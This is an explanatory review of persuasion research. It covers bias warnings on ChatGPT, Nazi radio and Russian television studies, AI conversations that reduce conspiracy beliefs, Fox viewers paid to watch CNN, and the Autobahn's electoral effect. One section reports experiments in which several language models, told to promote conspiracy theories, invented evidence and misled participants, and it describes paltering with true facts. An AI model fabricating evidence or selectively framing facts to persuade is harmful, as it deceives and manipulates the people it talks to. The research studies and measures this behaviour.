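General distrust of AI does not explain these results well, since Orchinik and Rand's warnings roughly halved persuasion without a detectable loss of trust. A mild reminder to be careful is not enough to reduce persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who saw a general notice advising them not to treat ChatGPT as a definitive source changed their minds about as much as people who saw a blank screen.

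The warnings that worked all gave people a reason to expect a one-sided argument. An "AI-generated" label doesn't do this, and neither does learning, before a conversation about social media, that the chatbot comes from China. This difference would explain most of the results in the table without any special role for party loyalty.

DiGiuseppe and Robison did not include a condition warning people that ChatGPT is biased in favour of their own party. Such a condition could show whether party loyalty adds to the warning's effect. If any slant makes people sceptical, this warning should reduce persuasion about as much as the original warning. If people are reacting against the other party, it should have little effect or even make ChatGPT more persuasive.

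Some discounting of a biased source is also perfectly reasonable. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 30% chance that rent control reduces the supply of housing. A neutral source would argue that it does with probability 0.8 if this is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the argument raises the Democrat's estimate to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

A right-leaning source might make the same argument with probability 0.4 even if its conclusion were false. The Democrat's estimate then rises only to 46%, half as large an increase, even though the Democrat has no wish to defend a party.

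If this explanation is right, the warning should affect a Republican who supports rent control differently. A supposedly left-leaning chatbot that argues against rent control is arguing against its own side, which should make it more believable. Yet the warning's effect persisted when the researchers accounted for whether a misconception matched the person's party. This is some evidence that people were reacting against the source itself, but it is weak because the groups were small and some misconceptions, such as the one about trade deficits, don't clearly belong to either party.

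The result also differs from that of telling people that their leader opposes a policy, after which they respond to arguments about as strongly as before. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that open hostility may reduce persuasion more than either. They cite an experiment by Jin Woo Kim in which the effect of information about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, fell from 6 percentage points to 3 when Kim reinforced people's party identities and presented the information rudely.

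A warning that protects people from bad arguments can also stop them from accepting good ones. ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, so people who read the party-bias warnings kept more of their misconceptions. The heavy warning used only true facts about Altman and real photographs, which a politician could use just as easily. According to the earlier draft of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the researchers told participants afterwards that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

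The 28% cut applies only to people who have already agreed to listen. Outside a paid study, such a warning could also keep people from starting the conversation. After the heavy warning, participants were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions.

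## Propaganda broadcast to divided populations

In survey experiments, people rarely move away from the position a message argues for, but two historical broadcasting campaigns did push part of their audience away. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that Nazi radio increased antisemitic acts where antisemitism had deep roots and reduced them where it did not. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) found that Russian television won over Ukrainians who already leaned towards Russia, while those opposed to Russia either did not move or moved further away.

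### Using reception as an experiment

People who choose a partisan radio station usually agree with it already, so a difference in views between listeners and non-listeners may not be an effect of the broadcasts. Researchers can instead compare places by how well they receive the signal. Reception depends on the transmitter's power, its distance and the hills in between, so a village behind a ridge may get a weaker signal than the village in front of it but otherwise be much like it.

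Suppose, with invented numbers, that a station campaigns for a party in a hilly region.

| Invented figures | Good reception | Poor reception | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who listen | 50% | 30% | 20 percentage points |
| Share who vote for the party | 42% | 40% | 2 percentage points |

Good reception raised the party's vote by 2 points, but it changed the habits of only one resident in five. If the broadcasts caused the whole difference, their effect on those residents was

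2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 percentage points.

Economists call reception an instrumental variable here, meaning something that changes people's exposure to a cause but has no other connection with the outcome. The calculation is valid only if reception has a real effect on listening, villages with good and poor reception are alike in other ways that affect votes, and reception affects votes only through the broadcasts.

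A small violation can bias the estimate a lot. If villages with good reception are also closer to a city, and would have given the party 1 point more anyway, the true effect is 5 points instead of 10. If reception had raised listening by only 5 percentage points, the same 1-point error would have added 20 points to the estimate.

Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, found signs that this happens often. They reanalysed 70 uses of the method in 67 articles from three leading political science journals. The instrumental variable gave a larger effect than an ordinary statistical comparison in 68 of the 70, and an effect at least five times as large in 24. This is suspicious because researchers usually use the method when they fear that the ordinary comparison exaggerates the effect. In studies without random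 assignment, the gap was widest where the instrument influenced exposure least, which is what hidden differences between places would produce. That pattern almost disappeared in studies with random assignment.

The published articles also tended to understate their uncertainty. By their own calculations, 10% of the results could have been due to chance. When Lal and colleagues used more careful methods, the share rose to between 17% and 35%, depending on the method.

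These are reasons for caution about the whole approach, but they do not show a fault in either broadcasting study. The German study appeared in an economics journal that was not among the three journals Lal and colleagues examined. A simple comparison of votes by reception, without the division, also avoids the worst of the problem with weak instruments, though it still requires that places with good and poor reception be otherwise alike.

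One possible check is to look at people who can't listen at home, such as households without a radio. If they also vote differently where reception is good, something else about those places may be responsible. But they can still hear about a broadcast from neighbours, so in a close-knit village the check could suggest another cause even when the broadcasts caused the whole difference.

### Radio in Germany

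Adena and colleagues estimated radio reception across Germany from the transmitters' location and power and the surrounding terrain. They could then follow the same places as the political content of the broadcasts changed.

The government of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Nazi rule, introduced political radio news that favoured its own side. Support for the Nazis then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis used radio in their campaign for the March election, and the effect reversed. Over the following months, radio helped the party enrol new members.

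This reversal is the best evidence that the broadcasts mattered. If places with good reception had voted less for the Nazis only because they were richer or more urban, they should have done so again in March 1933. Something else may still have changed at the same time. The Nazis fought that election with arrests and street violence, and if these were heavier in places with good reception, they could explain part of the shift.

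Once the Nazis had established their rule, radio propaganda led ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect depended on an area's history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured using evidence such as medieval pogroms. It was strongest where antisemitism had historically been high. Where it had historically been low, access to Nazi radio reduced these acts and denunciations compared with similar places with poorer reception.

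That is a reversal in behaviour, but the effect on people's opinions is less clear. A denunciation takes only one person, so a few dozen people can raise or lower a town's figures while most residents' views stay the same. In a town with little history of antisemitism, the broadcasts may have made some people more sympathetic to their Jewish neighbours. They may also have made would-be informers more aware that others around them disapproved. Counts of antisemitic acts can't separate these explanations.

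Towns with a history of antisemitism may also have differed from others in religion, trade or the strength of local Nazi organisations, and any of these could have changed how people responded to the radio. Better data on reception would not solve this problem, because towns' histories were not random even if reception effectively was. The study therefore gives good evidence that the effect differed between kinds of places, but weaker evidence that inherited antisemitism was the reason.

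The Nazi regime also used visible public works and terror, so the effects of radio do not measure Nazi propaganda as a whole.

### Russian television in Ukraine

Peisakhin and Rozenas studied Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. President Viktor Yanukovych had recently abandoned office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a conflict with Russian-backed separatists was developing in the east. Russian analogue television crossed the border, but because of the terrain, some Ukrainian settlements received it well while their neighbours could not receive it. The researchers compared votes in these settlements, then used a survey to examine individuals' viewing, political attitudes and voting.

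The researchers measured people's earlier commitments by their past support for pro-Russian candidates. Voters with that history were more likely to move towards the Russian position. Those who had been hostile to Russia either did not respond or turned further against it. The abstract of *Replication Data for "Electoral Effects of Biased Media"*, the study's public data archive, describes a substantial average increase in support for pro-Russian parties and candidates, but neither the abstract nor the researchers' own summary gives a figure.

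The average rose because the area had long favoured pro-Russian candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the broadcasts raise the pro-Russian vote by 6 percentage points among people who already lean that way and lower it by 2 points among everyone else. Where 70% of voters lean towards Russia, the overall change is

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = +3.6 points.

Where only 20% do, the same broadcasts cost the pro-Russian side votes:

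0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 points.

If 25% leaned towards Russia, the average change would be exactly zero, even though nearly everyone's chance of voting for that side had changed. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the campaign had failed and miss that it had driven the two groups further apart.

A party can also gain votes without changing anyone's mind. If 300 people in a settlement vote for pro-Russian candidates and 300 vote against them, and the broadcasts bring out another 100 pro-Russian voters, the pro-Russian share rises from 50% to 57%. Peisakhin and Rozenas tested for this with their survey and found that attitudes had changed too.

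The design depends on neighbouring settlements being alike apart from reception, which is more plausible over short distances than across the whole country. But if the Russian signal had been crossing the border for years, past votes for pro-Russian candidates could reflect earlier broadcasts. Some of the people the researchers counted as already sympathetic might then have been persuaded by Russian television before 2014. The signal also carried entertainment, so the comparison measures the effect of Russian television in general, including both entertainment and news.

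People who can receive a broadcast may not watch it. Kyiv Post's *Russian television not so prevalent in eastern Ukraine, study finds* reports a survey in which 72% of people in the unoccupied east got no political information from Russian television. Only 20% watched political content on it at least once a month, and fewer than 6% did so nearly every day. Viewing may have been more common in border settlements with a good signal. Still, the fewer people watch, the more each viewer must change, or pass on to others, to change a settlement's vote.

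### Why the results differ from survey experiments

Audiences had strong opinions about these broadcasters. According to openDemocracy, 30% of Ukrainian adults trusted Russia's Channel One at least somewhat, compared with 66% of ethnic Russians in Ukraine and 62% of people in the eastern regions of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv. In most survey experiments, by contrast, participants know little about the source of the argument they read. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it became less persuasive, but people still moved in the direction it argued for. Distrust alone therefore seems more likely to weaken a message's effect than to reverse it.

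A reversal is easier to explain if the broadcast also gives the audience a group cue. Imagine a voter who thinks it 50% likely that a candidate would defend Ukraine's independence. The voter expects Russian television to praise such a candidate with probability 0.2, and to praise a candidate who would not defend it with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, hearing the praise lowers the voter's estimate to

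(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 20%.

A voter who wants closer ties with Moscow could draw the same conclusion and like the candidate more. The two voters agree about what the praise means but move in opposite directions because they want different things. Parallel updating does not rule this out, because it concerns facts and arguments rather than group cues. A comparison based on reception can't separate the effects of facts and arguments from those of group cues.

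Cues explain less about the German reversal. Most listeners presumably already knew that the Nazis hated Jews, so another broadcast would have told them little about where the party stood. The reactions of people around them may have mattered more. In a town where neighbours had long shared the regime's view of Jews, someone who repeated a broadcast could expect agreement, and an informer might expect approval. Where tolerance was the norm, someone who did the same could lose friends or customers, and an aggressive broadcast might have prompted others to defend that norm openly. Participants who answer a survey alone and in confidence don't face these social reactions.

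Repetition could also turn tiny differences into large ones. Suppose each broadcast moves sympathetic viewers 0.1 points towards the broadcaster's position and hostile viewers 0.05 points away from it, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 100 broadcasts, if nothing faded, sympathetic viewers would have moved 10 points towards that position and hostile viewers 5 points away. An experiment with a single message and 1,000 people in each group could not detect the shift from one broadcast in either group. In practice, people forget much of what persuaded them, but a station that broadcasts every day can keep renewing the effect.

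Viewers can also avoid a station they dislike, whereas researchers pay participants to read the other side's case. Avoidance would explain why some hostile voters were not persuaded, but not why others moved further from the station's position, unless they had heard its message from someone else.

Broadcasters may also choose material to please the people who keep tuning in. Shirikov (2023) argues that autocrats often fail to change opinions and have to cater to what their supporters already believe. Programmes made this way would offer opponents little, whereas an argument written for an experiment usually aims to convince people who disagree.

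To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers could send people repeated messages over several weeks and randomly vary whether the source appears to be a partisan broadcaster or a neutral one. If opponents moved away from the argument only when the source appeared partisan, cues or distrust would be the likely cause. If they moved towards it in both cases, the content of the broadcasts or the listener's community would more probably explain the historical reversals.

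The answer also affects how a government should respond to foreign propaganda. In an interview covered in Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* (2015), Peisakhin warned that countering Russian coverage directly could do harm. According to Hromadske, partisan Ukrainian coverage might push pro-Russian viewers further away, and objective, fact-based journalism might work better than answering each Russian claim. The study gives some support to the warning about partisan coverage, because it measured the effects of partisan broadcasting. It provides much less evidence about corrections, which did not backfire in Wood and Porter's experiments.

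## Arguing with evidence about conspiracy theories

Corrections rarely backfire, but they may still do little to change firmly held beliefs. Psychologists have often used conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, as their main example of beliefs that evidence can't change. One common explanation is that these theories satisfy a need for certainty or control, so believers keep believing them whatever the facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections had not answered believers' own reasons. Short conversations with an AI that answered those reasons reduced belief by about a fifth. Later experiments showed that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories about as easily as out of them, unless it is required to be accurate.

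### Answering the believer's own reasons

A general article defending the Moon landings may not mention the flag that seems to wave, which could be what convinced a particular reader that the landings were faked. A chatbot can ask the reader why they believe this and explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out.

In two experiments, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory described the theory and the evidence they found for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it at 50 or above continued. GPT-4 Turbo then received their reasons and argued against the theory for three rounds, while control groups discussed a neutral topic with it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took about eight minutes.

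In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, 27% of believers ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false.

In the first experiment, belief had not detectably risen when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months. The interval for the change over two months was only about 2 points either way. Conversations about British policies, by contrast, lost more than half their effect within a month. This may be because political issues stay in the news, with new arguments on both sides, whereas someone may go months without hearing about the Moon landings, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

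Among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average in either experiment.

These figures come from the original article, which the researchers have since had to correct. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they published a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which has 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the 2010 study that made the backfire effect famous, has reproduced the result with students in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper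 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Removing parts of the conversation

The conversations were personal, polite and full of facts, and people may have thought the AI was impartial. In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers changed these features one at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows results from their first experiment, with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
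|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation introduced as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed detectably from the standard one. The restricted chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead, it told stories and appealed to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks.

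The instruction removed reasoning and sources as well as facts, as in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of facts. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the AI's purpose, for example, could have cut persuasion by as much as the 48% that Orchinik and Rand found for their warnings without being reliably detected.

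In a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, the researchers compared a full conversation with a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after the conversation and 1.4 in a control group. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%), so most of the persuasion doesn't depend on a long exchange.

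The message was still written for one person. A standard list of facts seems to work less well, judging by two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The experiments ran within days of two shootings, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a language model reduced belief in participants' own theories about these events by about 7 points compared with a neutral chat, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts.

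These experiments also show that a chatbot can persuade people when it has few facts to offer. Almost nothing was publicly known about Trump's attacker at the time. The AI argued less from evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more often pointed out that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. The effect was smaller than in most of the experiments on older theories, though the samples and models differed.

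### Whether the need for a conspiracy remains

The psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that the longings behind conspiracy beliefs remain after these conversations. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Sutton compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it.

The evidence so far shows little sign that people who give up one conspiracy theory adopt another, as they might if they still needed one. In the 2024 experiments, average belief in 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points after a conversation about a single theory.

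Costello, Rabb and colleagues also followed participants through later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. People who had earlier discussed their theory with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this incident. But the conversations in the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church. Evidence about one event may make people somewhat more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next, but not reliably.

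### Arguing for the theory

The chatbots in the 2024 experiments were accurate as well as persuasive. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims as true and none as false. If people had believed the chatbots because their claims were true, a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory should have been much less persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. This left room for belief to rise or fall and avoided comparing firm believers with firm sceptics. The AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. An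 automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
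| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about as far toward believing a conspiracy theory as away from it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, perhaps because the case for a conspiracy was newer to them.

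In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promoting a theory mostly made people take it a little more seriously, while arguing against it led some to abandon it almost completely.

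As in the election experiments, there was no neutral control group, so the gap between the two groups is the more reliable figure. That gap was nearly 26 points with the unrestricted GPT-4o.

### Requiring the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments. It was still about as effective as before at arguing against a theory, but arguing for one raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

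Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model wouldn't do as instructed. In 14.8% of those meant to promote a theory, it did not make the case, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. Belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6, belief in the rest must have risen by x points, where

0.852 × x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6, so x ≈ 8.

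The researchers attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this calculation nearly half of the drop came from weaker arguments in conversations where the model complied. The comparison is approximate because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment.

The average rise of 8 points also shows that the instruction has limits. A chatbot can mislead people with facts that are all true, a practice known as paltering. It could tell someone who doubts the Moon landings that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without adding that copies of the broadcast survive. The unrestricted GPT-4o raised belief by 10.7 points when it argued for a theory, even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A safeguard that checks claims one at a time would miss much of this kind of persuasion.

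Even without being told to be accurate, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to promote a theory in the fourth experiment. It complied in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations under the same instructions. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but most leading models in early 2026 did not, and a different version of GPT might not either.

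### Correcting the misleading conversations

To avoid leaving anyone misled, the researchers showed every participant who had heard the case for a theory a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. These participants then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one.

One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. This case was extreme, but average belief followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, the correction lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

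The correction more than reversed the harm, but people who were misled and then corrected still believed their theory about 6 points more than people who heard only the case against it, whose belief fell by 12.1 points. In the second experiment, the gap was about 10 points. The false case may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been less thorough because it focused on individual false claims rather than the whole theory.

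The correction also came within minutes, addressed every false claim, and reached everyone who finished the study. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never see a correction, and whoever writes one will rarely know exactly what the chatbot said. The researchers took their last measurement right after the correction, so nobody knows whether the false beliefs returned.

### What people would say in public

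The truth had a much larger advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models judged which side each post took.

After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points, and after Gemini by 4 points. All three models had substantially raised private belief, but chance could explain any of these increases in posting.

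Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, arguing against a theory affected posts more than arguing for it did, even among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position. However, participants didn't publish their posts, and the audience they imagined was the general public. Someone in a group that believes the theory might instead damage their reputation by doubting it.

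### Evidence that comes from the persuader

In all these experiments, the AI chose the evidence and described it. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, the model made about 35 claims in a typical conversation of five or six minutes. Participants would have had less than ten seconds to check each claim, even if they had done nothing else. People who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones during a conversation have to decide how much to trust the persuader.

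Checking each fact wouldn't solve the problem either, because the persuader chooses which facts to mention. Suppose someone thinks a theory is 50% likely, and a chatbot presents five true facts, each of which seems twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the person treats them as independent evidence, the odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, and their belief rises to 97%. But a model that has read millions of documents could probably find five suggestive facts about a false theory too. If it could always find them, whether or not the theory was true, hearing them should leave the person at 50%.

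Even when the chatbot is right, a participant who gives up a false theory has usually seen only a description of the evidence. Someone who watches an event or tests a claim in person doesn't have to rely on a persuader's honesty in this way. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points.

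### Is a conspiracy belief a group commitment?

These results are probably weaker evidence about committed audiences than they first appear, because for many people believing a conspiracy theory isn't like belonging to a party or a faith. Someone can doubt the official account of President Kennedy's assassination for decades without joining a group, and can stop doubting it without losing friends.

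*Just the Facts* offers the most direct test of whether friends and family make a belief harder to shift, because the researchers asked participants whether people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation reduced belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group, against about 13 points for all participants. This difference fits the idea, but the evidence is weak. The researchers estimated that going from no agreement to complete agreement would shrink the effect by 6.5 points, but the true figure could range from a 19-point reduction to a 6-point increase.

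Party affiliation made no reliable difference to how much people changed their beliefs, either in these experiments or in those on the Trump and Kirk shootings. But a Republican and a Democrat may believe the same theory about Kennedy, and neither party expects its members to believe it, so this result doesn't show that people readily abandon their party's beliefs.

Theories that do belong to a group are more informative. In the 2024 experiments, belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a claim closely tied to support for Trump, fell by 10.6 points (5.5 to 15.7). Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy*, also report that tailored conversations with AI reduced false beliefs about elections. Evidence can change these beliefs without a chatbot too. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes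 intensive training, held just before the 2024 election, that used a large amount of politically balanced evidence. Some theories are rooted in hatred of another group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that AI conversations weakened belief in these as well.

These findings suggest that people can respond to evidence even when a belief is tied to their group. But they concern factual claims, and a Republican can decide that the 2020 election was fair and remain a Republican. Choosing a candidate is closer to the group commitment itself, and American voters moved by only a few points when chatbots argued for the candidate they opposed. The two results come from different experiments, but together they suggest that evidence can change partisans' beliefs about an event more easily than whom they support.

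The results of these experiments are harder to apply to religious belief. Some religious claims, such as the age of a relic, can be checked against evidence, but others are about values or about things no document could settle. A believer may also depend on a congregation for friends, help and a place in the community, whereas participants here, as in the election experiments, answered in private. Researchers could test how much privacy matters by recruiting members of the same congregation or party branch and telling a random subset, before the conversation, that they would have to explain their final answers to the others.

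## When people see the evidence for themselves

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change a population's beliefs or behaviour. It rarely controls the evidence as fully as the chatbot did in the conspiracy experiments, because its audience also follows other news, goes shopping and talks to eyewitnesses. Direct evidence is what people observe or check for themselves rather than hear from a persuader, and it can affect a campaign in three ways.

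Contrary evidence conflicts with the campaign's claims, as when a government announces that food is plentiful while people queue outside empty shops. Confirming evidence fits the claims, as when the government promises a bridge and people watch it go up. Evidence about reliability concerns the persuader rather than any single claim. If a party newspaper reports a riot on a street that was quiet, people who live there have reason to doubt the paper's reports from elsewhere.

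### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested how a very committed audience responds to contrary evidence. In September 2020, two months before the American presidential election, they paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for four weeks.

The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. According to CJR (2022), 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans, and on average they watched 14 hours of Fox a week. All had said they would watch another channel for money. The researchers then paid 304 randomly chosen participants $15 an hour to watch CNN, and the other 459 were an unpaid control group. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman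 and Kalla say that the paid viewers correctly answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 quiz questions about the programmes, so most of them must have paid attention.

That month, CNN gave much more time than Fox to the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic and President Trump's handling of it. Fox concentrated on protests about race and presented voting by mail as open to fraud. The table combines results from Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* and Picot's interview.

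| Outcome | Paid CNN viewers compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Believed other countries had controlled the pandemic better | 6 percentage points more |
| Believed Joe Biden would end police funding | 6 percentage points fewer |
| Supported voting by mail | 7 percentage points more |
| Warmth towards Trump | 3 points lower on a rating scale |
| Party identification | No shift |
| Presidential vote | No detectable effect |
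| Opinion of CNN | No detectable effect |

With groups of this size, chance alone could move a simple difference between two percentages by about 7 points either way, though adjusting for participants' earlier politics can narrow that margin. The number of answers that moved in the direction of CNN's coverage is more convincing than any single difference.

Broockman and Kalla had thought this audience might reject everything CNN reported, because the participants disliked the channel and Trump had been attacking its credibility for years. The participants learned from CNN anyway, though they did not come to like it. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that their trust in Trump fell but their trust in Biden did not rise, and that their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly changed.

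Paid viewers were also more likely to disagree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad, by 0.20 standard deviations. Broockman and Kalla call this kind of omission "partisan coverage filtering" and found it on both channels. CNN, for instance, gave little coverage to Trump's part in getting Israel, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates to establish normal relations. Someone who watches only one channel can't easily notice what it omits, even if everything it reports is true.

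CNN's viewers saw another persuader's selection of events, which is not direct evidence in the strict sense, although Fox had no control over that selection. The payment also led participants to watch less Fox, so part of the change may have come from hearing less of Fox's case. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to pay a third group to replace some of its Fox viewing with, say, cookery programmes.

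The participants could have watched CNN at any time without being paid, and most stopped when the payments ended. Lempinen reports that after two months they had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla is more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, where he calls the later data inconclusive but says many of the effects seem to have faded. People may have forgotten what they learned, or watching Fox again may have changed their minds back. Since most of them returned to Fox, the experiment can't show which.

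### A motorway that seemed to prove the propaganda

The German regime of the 1930s began building the Autobahn, the world's first network of high-speed roads, and its propaganda credited the roads with the fall in unemployment. People could see the construction, which seemed to support the regime's claims. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) measured how the construction affected votes in more than 3,000 towns and cities.

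"Highway to Hitler" compares the election of November 1933, in which only the Nazi Party could stand, with the referendum of August 1934 that made Hitler both chancellor and president. Large-scale building of the autobahn began between the two votes. About 3,000 men were working on the roads in November and 59,000 the following August, but no stretch had yet opened to traffic.

Nationally, the regime's share of the vote slipped from 92% to 89.9%. In towns within 20 km of construction, the change in its support was about 0.9 percentage points more favourable than elsewhere. In the estimate with the largest effect, the difference between towns 1 km and 100 km from the works was 2.5 points. That sounds small, but few people were left to win over. The figures imply that only about 14.5% of eligible voters would otherwise have withheld their support, so the share of them who switched, known as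 the persuasion rate, was

2.5 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 17%.

Other versions of the analysis gave persuasion rates from 6% to 16%.

Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that the regime built first in places that were already moving towards it. Distance from the future roads did not predict changes in the Nazi vote before November 1933. They also calculated the cheapest route between each pair of cities that the planners wanted to connect, based mainly on the terrain, and used distance from that route as an instrumental variable. Of the towns within 20 km of such a route, 57% had construction nearby by the summer of 1934, compared with 11% of the others.

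With all the statistical controls, this method gave an effect about twice as large as the ordinary comparison did. Lal and colleagues are suspicious of that pattern, but here the routes predict construction well, which rules out one common cause of inflated estimates. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that errors in the old maps may have made the ordinary estimate too small.

The roads seem to have won votes only in combination with propaganda. Distance from construction made no detectable difference to the vote where radio reception was worse than the median, but the relationship was about four times as strong where reception was better. In places where an estimated 40% of people listened to the radio, the persuasion rate was around 30%.

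The roads did not support the propaganda's claims about the economy. Unemployment fell from 6 million in January 1933 to 2.5 million in the summer of 1934. Even if all 59,000 road workers had been unemployed before, they would account for less than 2% of that fall. In the 253 cities with suitable data, unemployment fell about as fast far from the works as near them. Stretches that the regime had approved but not begun had much the same effect on votes as those under construction. People could see the diggers, or at least the surveyors' stakes, but they had to rely on the regime's account of how the roads affected the economy.

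The regime's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, also had construction start in many places at once, which delayed the first usable road but made the project visible across the country. People can check such evidence in person and still be misled, because the campaign chose what they would see.

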